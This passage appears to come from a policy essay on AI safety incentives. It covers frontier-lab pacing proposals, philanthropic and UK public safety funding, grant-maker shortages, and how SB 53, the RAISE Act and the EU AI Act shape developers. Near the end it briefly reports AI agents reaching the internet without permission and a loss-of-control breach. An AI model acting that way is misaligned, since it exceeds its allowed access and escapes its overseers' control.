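Amodei did not offer to slow down much further alone. Under his September plan, companies and then governments would coordinate to limit the pace of progress, though he notes that some agreements between companies would raise legal problems. In November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. The employees' letter was also cautious in that its signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

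Critics think even Amodei's larger proposals are too weak. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slower development, and therefore an international agreement. In response to doubts about Anthropic's sincerity, Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't.

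One detail of the November essay comes close to separating missing knowledge from missing incentives as an explanation. Amodei proposed a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one, but Anthropic promised to wait only 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate, since the waits would total just 12 weeks over the six further generations of models he assumes.

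Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay AI far more capable than people by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. During the wait, researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which would be only slightly worse. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait would delay AI that fully automates AI research by two weeks and AI that can do nearly all office work by four weeks. Both sets of estimates use the AI Futures Project's model and assume that the waiting period applies throughout, so they don't independently confirm each other.

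Amodei knew the same things about the danger when he chose Anthropic's 14-day wait and the wait he would accept by law, which is at least four times as long. The main difference is that the law would also bind Anthropic's rivals. This suggests that competition, more than ignorance, limits what Anthropic will do alone. But he calls the 14 days an experiment, so part of the gap may reflect caution about an untried rule. Anthropic could show that caution played a part by lengthening its wait after the first few models, whether or not its rivals adopt one.

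## What happened when grants, public money or legal duties were added

Charities have no customers to lose and no investors who expect a return, so they don't face the competition that limits what Anthropic will do alone. A charitable funder that cares about everyone an AI system might harm is like a company with a b of 1 in the model. If missing knowledge is the main obstacle to safety work, such a funder should run out of good projects before it runs out of money. It should run out of money first if the main obstacle is weak incentives.

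### How much charities give

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (mostly training and recruiting people), and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It counts biosecurity separately.

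Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by a platform that handles small public grants, estimates what 13 funders give to AI safety.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | nothing | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
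| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32 million | about $138 million |
| Total | about $570 million | about $1.85 billion |

The totals are rough because they include some money twice when one funder gives through another. The 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own figure because it includes a second fund that also covers other catastrophic risks. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November, and Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page it has since removed. But Coefficient's own figures nearly tripled, so funding did grow.

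Coefficient gives two main reasons for spending more. It thinks AI powerful enough to transform society may arrive sooner than it used to expect, and it wants safety organisations to grow before a wave of new donors arrives. Neither reason is that safety has become easier to measure. Funders found uses for about three times as much money in a year when measurement improved much less, which is hard to reconcile with the view that nobody knows what to buy. The increase in spending doesn't show how much risk the money removed, and Coefficient treats dollars as only a proxy for progress.

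Much of the money also depends on the success of AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) linked a further $40 billion a year to two share listings. One of these, Anthropic's, has since gone ahead. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, though that money could go to many causes. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Manifund's founder, Chen (2026), asks what would happen if leading developers lost 80% of their value within two years. He suspects that the wealth of some of the biggest safety donors depends heavily on AI. Their funding could collapse just after charities have hired people to use it, although a crash might also slow the development of dangerous systems.

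### Public money and company credits

Governments don't need to make a profit either. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (October 2026) announced funding for four security programmes.

| Programme | Public money | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing AI systems, research and technical standards |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines and treatments |
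| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Using AI to find weaknesses in infrastructure and the economy |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Using AI to improve cyber defences |

EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) adds these up to £415 million. Only the institute's £120 million, or 29%, pays mainly for understanding and reducing the dangers of AI systems. The other £295 million protects against disease and hacking whether or not AI was involved. In the model, a faster vaccine reduces H, the harm a disaster would do, while a safer AI system reduces the disaster's probability. Both are useful, but the £415 million total is weak evidence of how much money AI safety research can use.

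Part of the biosecurity money goes to a new AI Biosecurity Lab. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts the lab's backing at up to £300 million, including £100 million from the government. OpenAI will supply £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will supply up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support.

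Credits are worth less than cash because the lab can't pay its scientists with them. They also cost the donor less than their stated value. If OpenAI spends 40p (an invented figure) to supply each £1 of credits, its contribution costs £40 million. Other companies also give in kind. NVIDIA, which designs AI chips, has promised British research on the safety and security of AI agents computing power that it values at $250 million over five years. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits for its training service.

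Gifts of computing credits help researchers who lack computing power, and Coefficient encourages its strongest grantees to ask for bigger computing budgets. But researchers who rely on a company's credits may be slower to criticise it.

AI companies have put less cash into shared research. In October 2023, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up an AI Safety Fund of just over $10 million, some of it from philanthropists. Manifund found no new grants from the fund in 2026 and thinks it is winding down. This is what we would expect if the free-riding argument is right. However, some developers support shared research in other ways. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, are among the backers of a British alignment research fund worth over £27 million.

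### What limits the funders

Coefficient says it will keep rejecting many good proposals so that it can concentrate on the most important ones. It also leaves money unspent because it has too few grant-makers. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, writes that when Coefficient hires one fewer than planned, millions of dollars usually "just sit in an account for another year". He expected each new hire to direct more than $30 million in their first year. Coefficient had also closed a public call for proposals because it didn't have enough staff to run it alongside other work.

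The whole field has few people choosing grants. Manifund's estimates add up to about 140 full-time staff at the 13 funders, including administrators, or one for every $13 million they expect to give in 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that, because of this shortage, much of the new money could take years to spend. Muehlhauser and 80,000 Hours, which Coefficient funds, were trying to attract people to these jobs, so they had a reason to stress the shortage. But Coefficient extended its application deadline because too few people had applied.

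One reader of Muehlhauser's post wasn't convinced. He named five established organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and asked why Coefficient didn't simply pay them. Muehlhauser gave several general reasons why a good organisation might still lack money:

- It wants money from other funders so that it doesn't depend on Coefficient.
- It could do some good with more money, but less than Coefficient requires.
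- Coefficient funded it recently and can't re-examine every grantee every few months.
- It is waiting for a review that nobody has time to do.

The last two reasons are staff shortages. The second reason is a judgement about returns, and someone with weaker evidence or a different view of the danger could easily judge differently.

Missing knowledge contributes to the shortage of grant-makers. According to Lightcone Commons, a platform that helps donors share the cost of grants, there are very few reliable proxies for telling good grants from bad ones, and applicants can game most of those. If a simple score could predict how much a project would reduce risk, one person could assess hundreds of projects. Without such a score, someone who knows the field well has to assess each large grant.

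Even experienced funders can misjudge whether a grant will improve safety. In 2017, Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, partly in the hope of influencing its approach to safety. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post thought the grant looked "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight". Open Philanthropy had no commercial reason to make the grant, and people still disagree about whether it made the world safer.

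Smaller funds are more often short of money. Grantmaking.ai received 581 applications in a $1 million round that closed in July 2026. According to Manifund, reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and the round funded 33 before the money ran out. If all 33 were among those endorsed, 58 endorsed projects got nothing. Funding those 58 at the average grant of about $30,000 would have cost less than $1.8 million, about a thousandth of what charities expected to give to AI safety that year.

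When its donors had more to give, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63 million across 115 grants in its main 2026 round, up from the $14–28 million it had expected. Its evaluators wanted to fund still more, but some of the grants they recommended did not go ahead, after a process that the organisers admitted had caused confusion and delays. At least by the evaluators' standards, a shortage of good ideas evidently did not limit funding in this round.

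In an older case, money was closer to being the only thing that changed. The Long-Term Future Fund received 35 applications a month in late 2021 and 90 a month in early 2023. At the end of 2022, donors had less to give, so the fund raised its standard for grants. Bergal (2023), who helped run the fund, calculated that the new standard would have excluded 28% of the grants it had made earlier in 2022. The fund used the same kind of ratings before and after, so it turned away work for lack of money that it would previously have funded.

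When Coefficient was still called Open Philanthropy, its staff had the opposite experience with technical research. Peter Favaloro, a grant-maker there, was "somewhat surprised" by how few excellent projects were ready to fund, though he also blamed a lack of technical staff. These accounts can all be right because they concern projects of different sizes. *We're building grantmaking.ai public funding infrastructure* points out that many small or early projects fall below the big funders' thresholds. Those funders want large organisations that can use tens of millions of dollars, and few exist.

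Coefficient has responded by helping to create such organisations. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to a new research organisation called Resolution. Muehlhauser says there are dozens of other projects that somebody should start, such as a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialised outside auditors. Coefficient's grant-makers lack founders for their ideas, and Coefficient wrote in a September post that there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

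Extra money can't immediately solve a shortage of people. Suppose funders pay 1,000 researchers $200,000 each, then double their budget to $400 million. If only 200 more qualified people can start within a year, competition for staff could push average pay up to about $333,000. Funders would then be spending twice as much for 20% more researchers. Higher pay does attract people from other fields over time, so the same budget may pay for more research in the second year than in the first.

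The charities' experience therefore partly supports both explanations. They turned away work they considered good, as the incentive explanation predicts. They also left money unspent because too few people could judge proposals or lead projects, a shortage that no new incentive for AI companies would fix quickly. That shortage may reflect weak past demand for these skills.

### Three laws

Laws test the incentive explanation more directly because they change what the developers themselves stand to lose. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that most measures for managing AI risk were still voluntary, but that a few places were making some of them legal requirements. The laws that matter most to frontier developers are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Both American laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing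 operations. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25.

| Law | Main duties | From when | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, report serious incidents within 15 days | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
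| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect models against theft | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53's strictest duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must write a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and give employees an anonymous way to report dangers. But the law doesn't set a maximum level of risk for models, so a company can write a weak framework and follow it.

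New York's law was stronger when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. The governor then negotiated changes that removed the ban, cut the fines and brought the law much closer to California's.

In Europe, developers can follow a code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the law. The code calls for independent outside evaluations of the most capable models, with some exceptions. SB 53 only requires developers to disclose how much outsiders took part in their tests.

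The size of the fines matters too. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million in revenue about every 12 minutes. Suppose a company's framework promises a test that would cost $5 million (an invented figure). If a $1 million fine were the only consequence, the company would save $4 million by breaking its promise, even if it were certain to get caught. Under the EU law, a company with Anthropic's revenue could face a fine of about $1.3 billion, so the expected fine for skipping a required $5 million test would exceed the savings if the chance of the full fine were above 0.4%.

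California's fine also doesn't increase with the size of the danger, so it barely raises the share of harm that a company bears. Its effect depends more on bad publicity and on the chance that lawyers will cite a broken promise in a later lawsuit.

### What companies changed

The clearest change is in companies' documents, and much of it came before SB 53 took effect. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Some were honouring voluntary promises from 2024, but others may have been preparing for the new laws, so comparing 2025 with 2026 could understate the laws' effect.

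Companies covered by the laws have also behaved very differently. Meta refused to sign the EU's code, although it still has to obey the AI Act, and then published the more detailed framework that raised its grade from the Future of Life Institute. xAI signed the code's safety chapter and must follow SB 53, but still got an F. It produced the required document, but the institute's reviewers could see little safety work behind it.

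Few other companies are available for comparison. DeepSeek and Alibaba probably fall below the computing threshold for California's main rules, and neither answered the institute's latest survey. But xAI, which the California law covers, and France's Mistral, which the EU law covers, didn't answer it either. There are too few companies, with too many other differences between them, to tell whether legal duties make developers more open in general.

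The first public dispute over SB 53 came within weeks, in February 2026, when a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyber ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods, and that its wording had been unclear. No fine appears to have followed. The group could make a specific complaint because OpenAI had published its rules, but the vague wording let the company dispute it.

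A law that enforces a company's own promises can also discourage it from making them. In 2026, after California's SB 53 came into force, several developers weakened their promises to pause. The timing is consistent with that effect, but competition is a better-supported cause because some of them explicitly made their promises depend on rivals. Anthropic had also written a separate framework to comply with the law and kept its main safety policy voluntary, so the promise to pause that it dropped may never have been legally enforceable.

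The summer's incidents showed further limits of SB 53. The law had required an anonymous reporting channel for almost five months when OpenAI's staff noticed agents reaching the internet without permission, but the warning still did not reach the right leaders. The law also counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face breach caused neither, so OpenAI may not have had to report it unless it met another part of the definition, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that greatly raises the risk of catastrophe.

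The causes of changes since August 2026 are especially hard to identify. On August 2, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers, within weeks of the breaches that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed. OpenAI's new monitoring and Anthropic's pauses came at about the same time, and both companies attributed them to what had happened to their models. No developer seems to have credited the three laws with a large increase in safety staff. Anthropic's decision to give outside evaluators lasting access goes beyond what the American laws require.

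### Paperwork and the demand for better tests

Critics of reporting duties argue that if nobody knows what good safety work looks like, a company can't write a useful report and will hire lawyers to describe whatever it already does. Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma" because governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people unprotected. A fixed computing threshold could be an example of a measure locked in too early, because developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing power.

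Published risk reports give outsiders something to check, although reports that all repeat the same boilerplate would support critics of reporting duties. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has already questioned the methodology of one risk report, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. If regulators and courts take such criticism seriously, a developer with a weak report will have a reason to pay for better evidence. A reporting duty could therefore create knowledge that didn't exist when the law passed.

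That demand will be weak if companies expect Congress to replace California's rules, because they will have less reason to invest in meeting them well. Mowshowitz also discusses a leaked draft of a federal bill from Anthropic, which would have overridden so much state law that he wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing.

So far, charities seem to be paying for more of the new testing capacity than companies complying with the law. Muehlhauser's critic named five organisations, including two that test AI models, METR and Apollo Research, and Coefficient has funded almost all five. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5–20 million for frontier developers that begin inspecting one another's security. A charity would have less need to offer such a prize if the three laws were already creating strong demand for inspections.
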